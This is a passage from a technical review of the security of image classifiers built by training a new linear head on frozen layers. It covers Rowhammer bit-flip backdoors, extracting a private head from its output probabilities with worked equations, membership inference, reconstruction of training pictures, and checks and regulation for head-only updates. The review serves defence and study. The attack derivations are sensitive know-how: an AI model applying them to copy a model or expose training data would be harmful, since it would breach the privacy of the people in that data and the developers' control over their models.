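All these one-bit figures assume that only the chosen bit changes. OneFlip relies on Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which heavy activity in one row of cells can corrupt bits in neighbouring rows. Li and colleagues reproduced such faults on two desktop machines, one with DDR4 memory and one with the older DDR3.

Roy and colleagues object that an attacker can't choose faults this freely. The cells that can fail differ even between chips of the same model, so the attacker may not be able to change the bit they want. Nearby bits also tend to change along with it, and a change in the exponent of another weight can do far more damage than the intended edit.

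They tested OneFlip with CIFAR-10 on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. It worked well in one case, a ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest faulty cells (A). The other five combinations went badly:

| Network | Memory module | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | B | 90.21% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20 | C | 90.21% | 64.2% | 66.7% |
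| VGG-16 | A | 93.34% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 | B | 93.34% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16 | C | 93.34% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

A backdoor that lowers accuracy by 12 to 41 points is noticeable. The average loss of 0.06% that Li and colleagues report is best read as a measure of how little changing one bit needs to disturb the network. It doesn't show what an attacker would achieve on the computer running the model.

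The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip. Roy and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own attack, and they gave every method a trigger of the same size and position, whereas the original OneFlip computes a pattern that can cover the whole image. This difference could explain part of the lower success rate, but not the loss of clean accuracy, which they measured on images without any trigger.

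The objection also doesn't rule out using memory faults to plant backdoors. Roy and colleagues' ROBBIN attack takes into account all the faults that a particular module produces instead of relying on a single one. It reached a success rate of about 90% with clean accuracy above 83% on all three modules. However, it is less precise than a one-bit edit to the head because it alters many bits in different parts of the model, and it lowers ResNet-20's accuracy by about five points.

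Part of that 90% also comes from the trigger alone. The trigger made an unaltered ResNet-20 predict the attacker's class 49% of the time at full precision and 62% with quantised weights.

### Protecting the weights in memory

Scanning a model for backdoors before deployment can't stop an attack like OneFlip, because the model is still clean at that point. The defence has to protect the copy of the model in memory.

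Some hardware has built-in protection. Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits, which let it detect or repair many faults. Li and colleagues say it makes these attacks harder but is rare in consumer machines. It is common in servers, and the attack is supposed to happen on shared servers, so results from desktop machines probably overstate the danger there. Many DDR4 modules also have target row refresh, which restores the charge in rows next to heavily used ones. Researchers have found ways around it, and the modules in these experiments failed despite such measures.

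Software can add to this. Roy and colleagues propose testing a machine's memory in advance and never placing model weights in the parts that can fail. On module B, this restored ResNet-20's clean accuracy to 91% and reduced the success of their attack to the level of the trigger alone. Avoiding those parts would make 7.1% of the least vulnerable module and 60.9% of the most vulnerable one unavailable for weights, and few operators would accept the larger loss.

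Reloading the model from disk usually removes the altered bits, since the saved file is unchanged. An investigator who reloads a suspect model before examining it will therefore find no evidence of the fault. However, Li and colleagues warn that if the fault occurs near the end of training, the program will save the altered weight along with the others, and reloading will then restore the backdoor.

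A program can also compare the weights in memory with a trusted copy at regular intervals. Li and colleagues object that an attacker can alter a bit between two checks, and that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth. Checking only the head should use little of either, because a program could check the ten-class ResNet-50 head from the first section more than a thousand times with the resources needed to check the whole network once. Frequent checks of the head would leave only a short time for a OneFlip backdoor to work, but they would miss any fault in the frozen layers.

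## What outsiders can learn about the head and its training data

A developer who keeps the head private may still release enough information for others to rebuild it. Breier, Jap and colleagues (2020), in *SNIFF*, point out that anyone with the public layers can compute the head's input for any picture. If the service also returns the output probabilities, the head is the only unknown. The attacker must first know which pretrained model the developer used, but the outputs can reveal that too.

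### Solving for the head

The softmax function divides every class's exponential by the same sum, so that sum cancels when one probability is divided by another:

ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + bᵢ − bⱼ

The attacker can compute log(pᵢ/pⱼ) from the probabilities the service returns, and φ(x) from the public layers. Each picture then gives one linear equation, log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·φ(x) + (bᵢ − bⱼ), where the unknowns are the differences between the two classes' weights and biases. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so there are 2,048 unknown weight differences and one unknown bias difference. 2,049 pictures determine them all if their feature vectors, each extended by a 1 for the bias, are linearly independent. The service returns the probabilities of all classes for each picture, so the same 2,049 queries work for every pair of classes.

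For a ten-class head, this yields nine independent sets of differences, or 18,441 numbers, although the head has 20,490 parameters. The remaining 2,049 degrees of freedom don't affect the probabilities, because adding the same list of numbers to every row, or the same constant to every bias, changes all the scores equally. The attacker's copy therefore gives the same probabilities as the original on every picture.

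Sometimes the attacker can also work out the remaining numbers. Under plain gradient descent, the changes to the rows sum to zero at every step, because the probabilities and the correct labels each sum to 1. If the head started at zero, its rows still sum to zero after training, so the attacker can calculate each row from the differences between rows.

This takes far fewer queries than ordinary black-box attacks. The one that Rezaei and Liu used for comparison needed more than a million. Their face network had 4,096 features, so an attacker could have recovered its head from 4,097 exact answers and gained white-box access.

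The method needs a linear head and unchanged frozen layers. Adding a hidden layer to the head makes the equations nonlinear, but this isn't a reliable defence. Breier and colleagues cite an earlier attack that used a two-layer network's raw scores to recover its weights with an error of 9 × 10⁻⁷.

### Rounded probabilities and bare labels

Rounding the probabilities makes the equations inexact. In the first section's softmax example, the two highest scores differ by 1, but their rounded probabilities give ln(0.67/0.24) = 1.027. The relative error grows as the probability shrinks. With two decimals, a probability of 0.02 can be off by a quarter of its value, and anything below 0.005 appears as zero, which leaves no usable ratio.

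An attacker can compensate by sending more pictures, preferably ones the network classifies with low confidence, and finding the head that best fits all the outputs. The copy doesn't have to be very precise. In the 11 networks Breier and colleagues tested, a head with parameters correct to two decimal places had the same test accuracy as the original.

If the service returns only a label, each answer shows only which score is highest. With two classes, the attacker can blend a picture of one class gradually into a picture of the other and look for the blend at which the label changes. The two scores are equal there, which gives an exact equation again:

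(w₁ − w₂)·φ(x) + b₁ − b₂ = 0

Halving the interval 20 times locates the change to within a millionth of the blend. The overall scale of the weights can't be recovered from labels, so 2,048 such points are enough, or about 41,000 queries. The copy then gives the right labels but not the right confidence. In this idealised calculation, recovery is still possible when the probabilities are hidden, but it takes roughly 20 times as many queries.

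### Recovering exact weights with hardware faults

*SNIFF* describes another route, for an attacker who owns a device that runs the model. The attacker uses a hardware fault to flip the sign of one product in the head, wⱼᵢφᵢ(x), which lowers the score of class j by twice that product. If z is the normal probability of class j and z̃ the probability after the fault, then

wⱼᵢ = [ln(z / (1 − z)) − ln(z̃ / (1 − z̃))] / (2φᵢ(x))

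The attack recovers each weight itself, not just the difference between two weights. In the tests the error was at most 10⁻¹³, the limit of the software's arithmetic. But the attack needs one precise fault for every parameter of the head, and Breier and colleagues appear to have simulated the faults in software. Someone who only wants a working copy can get one much more easily with ordinary queries.

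### Whether a picture was in the training set

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given example was in a model's training set. *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a disease model, where knowing that a patient's records were in the training set can reveal that the patient has the disease. The attack works because a network usually makes smaller errors on its training examples than on new ones.

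Zou and colleagues trained an attack classifier on the outputs of a shadow model, which the attacker trains on known data. Against fully fine-tuned networks, the classifier's AUC (0.5 for guessing) was 0.954 on CIFAR-100, 0.994 on flowers and 0.998 on faces. The attack weakened steadily as they froze more of the network's five blocks. They think this is because the network had less opportunity to retain its training data.

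However, their experiment did not test retraining only the head. They report that freezing all five blocks left no parameters to train, so the sharp drop at that point does not show how much a newly trained head leaks.

#### How the risk depends on examples per class

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured that leakage directly. They used LiRA, an attack that trains many shadow models, half with a given picture and half without it, then checks which group's outputs the target model's output fits better. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights but must know how the developer trained the head and have data similar to the training data.

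The table shows results for linear heads on a frozen ResNet-50. The last two columns give the share of training pictures that the attack identified when it also wrongly flagged 10% or 0.1% of other pictures as training pictures.

| New task | Classes | Examples per class | Identified, 10% false positives | Identified, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8 | 91.1% | 32.4% |
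| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 64 | 44.4% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1,024 | 21.4% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 16 | 89.7% | 42.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 64 | 63.4% | 26.9% |
| Patch Camelyon (tissue samples) | 2 | 256 | 27.2% | 2.2% |
| Patch Camelyon (tissue samples) | 2 | 65,536 | 10.6% | 0.2% |

The low false-positive column matters most for privacy. With eight examples per class on CIFAR-10, an attacker given equal numbers of training pictures and other pictures would be right about 99.7% of the time when identifying a picture as a training example.

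A simplified head explains why more examples help. Suppose that each row of W is just the average feature vector of the S training examples in its class. Let f be the feature vector of the picture in question, m the true average of its class, and Σ the covariance matrix, which describes how features vary within the class. Including the picture raises its own score by about f·(f − m)/S. The random choice of the other examples makes the same score vary by about √(fᵀΣf/S). The attacker has to detect the first effect against the second, and their ratio is

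f·(f − m) / √(S fᵀΣf)

The ratio is inversely proportional to the square root of S, so four times as many examples should halve the attacker's advantage, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Real heads follow this only roughly. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 1,024 examples per class should divide the advantage by four, but at a 10% false-positive rate it fell from 34.4 to 11.4 percentage points, a factor of about three.

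Attackers tend to identify more of the training pictures when there are more classes. With 32 pictures per class from a collection of cat and dog breeds, the attack identified 2.9% of the training pictures for two classes and 16.6% for 32 classes, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016) had already reported this pattern for other kinds of model.

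#### Unusual pictures and better-informed attackers

Average results understate the risk to the most exposed people. On Patch Camelyon, with a head on a vision transformer, the advantage for the most vulnerable image fell slowly, roughly as S^(−0.27). Halving it would take about 13 times as much data, rather than four times as much.

An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. In *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*, Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) found LiRA the strongest attack in most of their tests. But on Patch Camelyon with many examples per class, it did worse than an attack that has the model's weights and every training record except the one in question. The simplified head may explain this result. An attacker who knows all the other examples doesn't have to treat their contribution as random, so a large dataset no longer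 hides the remaining one. Knowing that much is a very demanding assumption, but the result shows that LiRA's low success rates on large datasets don't guarantee that a better-informed attack will fail.

Restricting the service's answers gives limited protection here as well. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Classification Models* (2020) lists rounding the probabilities or showing only the top few as proposed defences. But the paper also discusses an attack that needs only labels: it calls an example a member if the model classifies it correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

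½ + (training accuracy − test accuracy)/2

A head with perfect training accuracy and 80% test accuracy therefore lets this attack be right 60% of the time.

#### Training fewer weights is not always safer

*On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* (2023) found head-only training consistently more vulnerable to leakage than FiLM, which also trains small scale-and-shift adjustments throughout the network. The paper suggests that FiLM generalises better, so its training examples stand out less. The comparison contrasts with the results of Zou and colleagues, which suggest that freezing more layers always reduces leakage.

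With ten examples per class of CIFAR-100, LiRA identified 82.2% of the head's training pictures at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is nearly twice the rate that Tobaben and colleagues found with 16 per class, so the figures depend heavily on the set-up. Even so, a linear head can fit a small training set exactly when the layers below it are frozen.

When the pretrained model is public, freezing doesn't change the privacy risk to the original pretraining data either, because an attacker can use the original model. Zou and colleagues could detect membership in that data with an AUC of 0.906 from the pretrained model, but did no better than guessing from fully fine-tuned versions of it.

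### Reconstructing training pictures

Someone who has the head's weights can sometimes recover the training pictures. Oz, Yehudai and colleagues did this in *Reconstructing Training Data From Real-World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) for heads with one hidden layer of 500 units on frozen image transformers. Most of the heads were trained on 100 pictures, and nearly all were over 95% accurate on new ones.

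The method starts from a theoretical result about two-class networks trained for a long time by gradient descent. Their weights θ approach a sum over the training examples,

θ = Σᵢ λᵢ yᵢ ∇h(φ(xᵢ)), with λᵢ ≥ 0

where yᵢ is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and ∇h is the gradient of the head's output with respect to its weights. Only examples near the decision boundary have a positive λᵢ. Oz and colleagues search for feature vectors and values of λᵢ that reproduce the known weights, then compute a picture to match each feature vector.

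Many of the reconstructions clearly resemble particular training pictures, such as a plate of food or an animal. They were best for the ViT and DINO transformers, while those from CLIP often matched only the kind of object. Turning one feature vector into a picture took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and the search produced tens of thousands of candidates. For their main results, Oz and colleagues picked the best candidates by comparing them with the real training data, which an attacker wouldn't have. They also showed that the method works without that data if similar candidates are grouped and only the averages of the largest groups are converted.

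Linear heads resisted this attack, probably because their weights give too few equations to determine the training data. Each transformer feature vector has 768 entries, so 100 pictures with one λ each give 76,900 unknowns. Each weight gives one equation. The head with a hidden layer has about 385,000 weights, or five for every unknown. A two-class linear head has 769 weights, or one for every hundred unknowns, so countless different training sets would fit it.

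Convolutional networks were also harder to invert, and the method works much worse on heads trained without weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A linear head on a frozen ResNet-50 is therefore a poor target for this attack, though LiRA shows that the head can still reveal whether a given example was in its training data.

### Reconstructing the picture behind an answer

*Model Inversion Attack against Transfer Learning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) uses "model inversion" to mean reconstructing an input from the scores the model gave it. The input can be a new patient's X-ray, so the attack also threatens people whose pictures were never in the training set.

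The attacker has the pretrained model, the downstream model's scores for the victim's picture, and fewer than ten examples per class of the new task, but never queries the downstream model. In one version of the attack, the attacker trains a network to turn the pretrained model's outputs back into pictures, then uses the few examples to adapt it to the downstream model's scores. The other version needs none of the pretrained model's training data. The attacker builds an imitation of the downstream model and learns to invert the imitation.

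Ye and colleagues report reconstructing highly recognisable faces and handwritten digits. But ten probabilities contain only nine independent numbers, far too few to specify a picture. The inversion network must supply the rest from what it learned about similar pictures, so a convincing reconstruction could show details that were not in the original. Freezing helps the attacker because the frozen layers are public and make up most of the model to be inverted.

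### Training the head with differential privacy

A training method is differentially private if adding or removing any one example changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers usually achieve this by limiting each example's contribution to a training step and adding random noise to the total.

Differential privacy limits every membership attack, even by an attacker who knows all the other training examples. The share of members identified can't exceed e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. For ε = 2 and a 0.1% false-positive rate, the limit is 0.74% plus δ. *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification* found that an attack identified 0.3% of members at that setting, with ten examples per class and FiLM. It found little or no difference between FiLM and head-only training at the same ε.

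Training only the head makes this cheaper in two ways. The noise goes into every trained parameter, so its total length grows with the square root of their number, while the limit on each example's contribution stays fixed. For a ten-class ResNet-50, full fine-tuning would add noise about 34 times as long. The program must also measure each example's gradient separately. That gradient has one number for each trained parameter, so it is much smaller for a head, where its length follows directly from the stored feature vector:

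‖p − y‖ √(‖φ(x)‖² + 1)

More data is a poor substitute for the noise added in private training. Tobaben and colleagues extrapolated how many examples per class a two-class head would need for its measured risk to fall to the bound for ε = 1. They got 19,000 for the average picture at a 0.1% false positive rate, and 7 million for the most exposed picture even at 10%. They add that with tens of thousands of examples per class and a good pretrained model, private training often has a negligible effect on accuracy anyway. The loss of accuracy should be greatest for small datasets, where there are fewer examples to offset the same noise.

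The guarantee covers anything computed from the head, including its weights, so it still holds if an attacker recovers them. It doesn't cover the data used to pretrain the frozen layers or the pictures that users submit later.

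## Checking a head-only update to a model that others use

Suppose a maintainer publishes an image classifier built on ResNet-50 that several products use, then releases an update with a note that only the head has changed. The product teams can run six checks before installing it, though a head trained on well-made poisoned images could still pass them all. They can hash the frozen layers, verify the file's signature, compare old and new predictions, test each class or person separately, inspect the head's weights, and repeat the training.

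### Hashing the frozen layers

A cryptographic hash of the frozen layers shows whether they are identical to those in the last release. The team must hash them separately from the head, because a new head changes the hash of any file that contains it. The hash must also cover the running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which can change even when the weights stay fixed. ResNet-50 has 53,120 of these averages. PyTorch doesn't count them as parameters, so a script that hashes only the parameters will miss them.

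A mismatched hash doesn't prove that someone tampered with the frozen layers, since converting the weights to a lower precision also changes the hash, though it changes hardly any predictions. The layers could also be unsafe even if the hash matches, because a backdoor could have been there from the start. The hash also doesn't cover the surrounding code, which might resize images differently or leave dropout on.

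If the frozen layers match and the code is the same, a short formula describes everything that a new linear head can do. Let ΔW and Δb be the changes in the weights and biases. The scores for image x then change by

ΔW φ(x) + Δb

and the margin of class i over class j changes by at most

‖Δwᵢ − Δwⱼ‖ ‖φ(x)‖ + |Δbᵢ − Δbⱼ|

Suppose no feature vector is longer than 20, the difference between the head's weight rows for classes i and j has changed by a vector of length 0.02, and the biases are the same. The margin between the two classes can then change by at most 0.4. If the old head scored class i more than 0.4 above class j for some picture, the new head still scores i higher, even if nobody has tested that picture. A head retrained from new random weights may have changed too much for this bound to be useful.

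### What a signature proves

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, runs a project for signing models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs. A user's software can then recompute the hashes and compare them with the manifest. The project supports ordinary key pairs, self-signed certificates and Sigstore, a public signing service.

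Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced the first full version of Model Signing in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (April 2025). According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the OpenSSF format to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

The manifest has one hash per file. If the head and the frozen layers share a file, a valid signature can't show which of them changed. A maintainer can solve this by shipping the head as a separate file. Every user can then confirm that the frozen layers have the same hash in the old and new manifests.

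A signature is no evidence that the head is good. A maintainer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data, or who has planted a fault, can still sign the file. And if the product checks the signature only when it loads the model, it will miss a bit that changes in memory afterwards.

### Negative flips

Once the team knows the frozen layers match, it can compute each test image's features once and run both heads on them. A million ResNet-50 feature vectors take about 8 gigabytes, and running a ten-class head on all of them takes seconds.

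This comparison reveals changes that cancel out in the average. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define a negative flip as an input that the old model classified correctly and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all test inputs, so

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

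A new model can therefore have the same accuracy as the old one and still break thousands of answers, meaning that it gets them wrong where the old model got them right. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one network with the other would break up to half of those answers, or 5.2% of the total, and fewer if both networks were wrong on some of the images. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 broke 3% of answers.

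Such flips matter because other software may depend on the old answers. Yan and colleagues say this is why companies rarely update deployed models, even though better ones keep appearing.

#### Training a model to flip less

Yan and colleagues propose a training method named focal distillation, which keeps the new model's scores close to the old model's, especially on images that the old model got right. It minimises

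cross-entropy + (α + βr) · ½‖s_new(x) − s_old(x)‖²

where r is 1 if the old model classified x correctly and 0 otherwise. They trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, then trained the same architecture again on the same data. The old network's error was 30.24%.

| How they trained the new network | Error | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| More weight on images that the old network got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
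| Matching scores only on those images (α = 0, β = 1) | 31.52% | 5.25% |
| Matching scores equally on all images (α = 1, β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation (α = 1, β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two thirds of the negative flips and raised the error by only 0.18 points. But setting β to 20 raised the flips to 6.94% and the error to 33.55%. Using the average scores of 16 networks both before and after the update reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but a product would have to run all 16.

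For a linear head on frozen layers, the term that focal distillation adds is convex in the new weights, so the training problem stays convex. But the method assumes that the old head is worth copying. If the maintainer is replacing the head because it may contain a backdoor, focal distillation could restore it. Feature Shift Tuning penalises resemblance to the old head for this reason.

#### How many flips to expect from a new head

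Yan and colleagues didn't test head-only updates, but they did test a close case, a network fine-tuned from its old weights on twice as much data. Its error fell from 28.58% to 24.92%, but 3.28% of its answers were negative flips (wrong where the old network was right), compared with 3.98% for a network trained from scratch. In theory, a new head should cause fewer negative flips than fine-tuning did, because the features stay the same and training the head is a convex problem, so the result doesn't depend much on the starting weights.

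An update that adds classes is riskier. When Yan and colleagues went from 500 ImageNet classes to 1,000, 8.05% of the answers on the original 500 classes were negative flips, and focal distillation reduced this only to 7.37%. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) attributes such flips to shrinking margins, because adding classes pushes the existing ones closer together. Even a confident correct answer can then change when the boundary moves slightly. In a linear head, an answer can flip even if every old row stays the same, because a new row may give an old picture a higher score than the old rows do. Protecting the old classes' margins may, however, make the network learn the new classes poorly.

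#### Mixing the old and new heads

Another way to reduce flips is to average the weights of the two models. *RAGFlip* (2026), which measures negative flips in search systems, credits Schumann and colleagues (2024) with using this method to reduce flips while keeping the new model's gains. It has an unusually strong guarantee for linear heads on the same frozen layers. Let

W_mix = (1 − λ)W_old + λW_new, with λ between 0 and 1

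and mix the biases in the same way. Every margin of the mixed head is then the same weighted average of the old and new margins. If both heads classify a picture correctly, both have positive margins over every other class, and so does the mixture. The mixed head can therefore break an old correct answer only where the new head also breaks it. It may also lose some of the new head's improvements, so the maintainer has to choose λ by testing.

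A product can also keep both models and choose between their answers for each input. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes this approach, along with one by Xie and colleagues that trains a model under a limit on its negative flip rate. Keeping two whole networks takes a lot of memory, but a second ten-class head for ResNet-50 takes only 82 kilobytes.

#### Reading a flip rate

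Papers don't all use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right. With that denominator, the 6.44% for ResNet-18 becomes 6.44/0.6976, or 9.2%.

The flip rate also depends on the models' error rates. If the two ResNet-18 networks had made independent errors, the expected flip rate would have been 0.6976 × 0.3029, or 21.1%. Yan and colleagues therefore also report the observed rate as a fraction of the expected one, 6.44/21.1 or about 30%, which makes it easier to compare updates between models of different accuracy.

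Running both the old and new models is the only reliable way to find the flips. Yan and colleagues found that the networks tended to be uncertain about the flipped images, but uncertainty didn't clearly separate those images from the rest. *No Universal Signal* came to a similar conclusion for language models.

If the team tests 100,000 random inputs and finds no negative flips, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 100,000. This bound applies only to inputs of the same kind as those tested. An attacker's trigger won't be in the sample. If the old head had the same backdoor, even a test with the trigger would show no flip.

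### Failures that an average hides

Suppose the model recognises faces, and the test has 1,000 people with 100 pairs of photos each. If the new head fails on every pair for one person whom the old head always got right, average accuracy falls by

100 / 100,000 = 0.1 percentage points

An improvement of 0.2 points on everyone else would more than hide this effect. Chance can also hide it in a smaller test. With 10,000 new pairs and 99% accuracy, the standard error is about 0.1 points, as large as the effect.

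Testing each person separately makes the failure obvious and takes few photos. Suppose the model normally fails on 1% of pairs, and the team tests five pairs per person and investigates anyone with at least three failures. If failures are independent, the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 people is only about 1%. A person hidden by Weight Surgery, with a failure rate of about 97%, would almost certainly be flagged. Real failures are not fully independent, because one bad photo can spoil several pairs, so the team should use different photos for each pair.

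The same method works for classes, hospitals or types of camera, as long as someone has thought to separate them. It fails for people who aren't in the test set. At a border post, for example, a face recognition system compares the faces of strangers, and nobody can test all of them in advance.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in AI 100-2, its report on attacks against machine learning. Standard measures such as accuracy usually reveal poisoning that damages the whole model, but NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against".

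### Inspecting the head's weights

Inspecting the weights of a linear head can reveal some tampering. OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), a podcast episode about model signing, warns that people can't find malware in an AI model by looking at its weights, which is slightly too pessimistic for a linear head. An inspector can look for a class with an unusually large bias, and the rank check finds the basic form of Weight Surgery. Comparing the new head with the old one can also help. Retraining normally changes nearly every weight, so a new head that differs in only one row deserves an explanation.

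These tests find only the kinds of edit the inspector looks for. A head trained on poisoned data has weights that look normal because an ordinary training program produced them. NIST also cites research showing that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data unless the defender assumes something about the attack.

A more general approach is to train a second classifier on many clean and backdoored models until it can tell them apart. NIST points out that this requires thousands of example models, which takes a lot of computation. Training only heads takes much less. PyTorch's ants-and-bees example takes 28 seconds, and at that rate a team could train a thousand heads in under eight hours, though the method might not work well on them.

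### Repeating the training

If the maintainer publishes the training data, code and settings, someone else can train the head again and compare the results. A match shows that the published head came from the declared data. The comparison would also expose edits made after training, including some that leave no visible mark on the weights.

Repeating the training is far easier for a head than for a whole network, but the results may still differ slightly because they can depend on the random starting weights, the order of the images and the type of processor. NIST describes this randomness as an obstacle to verifying training in general. It also describes an attack in which someone manipulates the random choices made by dropout to make the model worse on particular classes. A maintainer should therefore also declare the random seed.

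Convex training offers a way around the randomness. Suppose the maintainer minimises

f(W, b) = cross-entropy + (μ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖b‖²)

where the second part is a penalty on large weights and biases. This function has exactly one minimum, and the distance from the published head to that minimum is at most

‖∇f‖ / μ

where ∇f is the gradient at the published head. The checker can compute it in a single pass through the data, without retraining anything. If μ is 0.001 and the gradient's length is 0.00001, the head is within 0.01 of the minimum. For a feature vector of length 20, no score can then differ by more than about 0.2 from the ideal head's.

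For this check to work, the maintainer must include the penalty when training the head and continue until the gradient is tiny. Without the penalty, a head that classifies all its training data correctly has no finite best weights, because larger weights always reduce the loss further. If the maintainer stops training after a few passes, the head may also be far from the minimum even though nobody has tampered with it.

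Repeating the training can't reveal whether the declared data was poisoned, since the same poisoned pictures will produce the same harmful head. The checker also needs access to the data. A hospital often can't publish its scans, so it might have to let an outside auditor run the check on the hospital's computers.

### Current security guidance

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, includes transfer learning attacks among its ten main risks for machine learning. FINOS's *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, a copy of the list for the financial industry, labels them ML07:2023. Data poisoning (ML02) and supply-chain attacks (ML06) have separate entries, although a malicious head-only update could involve all three.

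NIST also warns that latent backdoors can survive a new head, and its advice is more specific. It recommends keeping records of where models and data came from, and checking downloaded data against the publisher's hashes. It also advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and design the rest of the product to limit the harm from a bad output. For instance, a door lock could require a code as well as a face match. NIST calls the design of models that can withstand supply-chain poisoning "a critical open problem".

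Updates need particular care because attackers can poison the new data. NIST describes a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, in which attackers submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that shares information about malicious files, and caused that family to be misclassified. In this case and the others that NIST describes, the attackers made their poisoned samples after the model's release and relied on the model being updated with new data. A maintainer who retrains a head on users' pictures gives attackers the same opportunity with every release.

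### When the law treats an update as a new product

How a change is regulated depends mainly on its effect under the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems and the US rules for medical devices. The EU's guidelines for general-purpose models instead use the size of the change, measured in computing power.

#### High-risk systems in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The number of changed weights is not part of the test, so retraining a head of 20,490 parameters could qualify if it gave the system a new purpose or made it unreliable for one group of people. A large retraining might not qualify if the provider had planned and assessed it in advance.

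A head-only update can also change who is legally responsible for a model. A distributor, user or other third party that makes a substantial modification may take on the duties of a provider, according to datalawgy in *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A company that downloads a high-risk system and replaces its head could therefore become responsible for the whole system, including frozen layers it did not train.

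Companies still have little official help in deciding what counts as a substantial modification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications in June, according to the think tank CERRE's report *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The compliance deadlines are 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

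#### General-purpose models in the EU

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become its provider under the AI Act. The indicative threshold in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model.

A head-only update falls far below the threshold. Yan and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks for 90 passes through about 1.28 million images. If training on an image takes three times as much computation as running the network on it, their training equals about 346 million runs. Computing the features of a million images to train a new head takes one million runs, or about 0.3% of the original computation, and training the head itself adds very little. An ordinary ImageNet classifier isn't a general-purpose model anyway, so the threshold matters only for heads on much broader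 models.

#### Medical devices in the US

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new marketing submission if a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A new head for a cancer detector could easily meet that test. However, a manufacturer can get approval for future updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

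The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The testing part must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer chooses before making the change. If an update follows the authorised plan, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The FDA issued a newer final version in August 2025 with the same three parts.

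The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be breaking the law. For example, if an update fails its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

The FDA recommends that test data represent the device's intended patients, including by age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease, and generally come from different sites than the training data. A plan for replacing heads could use the checks above as acceptance criteria, requiring identical hashes for the frozen layers, a negative flip rate no higher than a set maximum, and a minimum accuracy for each group of patients.
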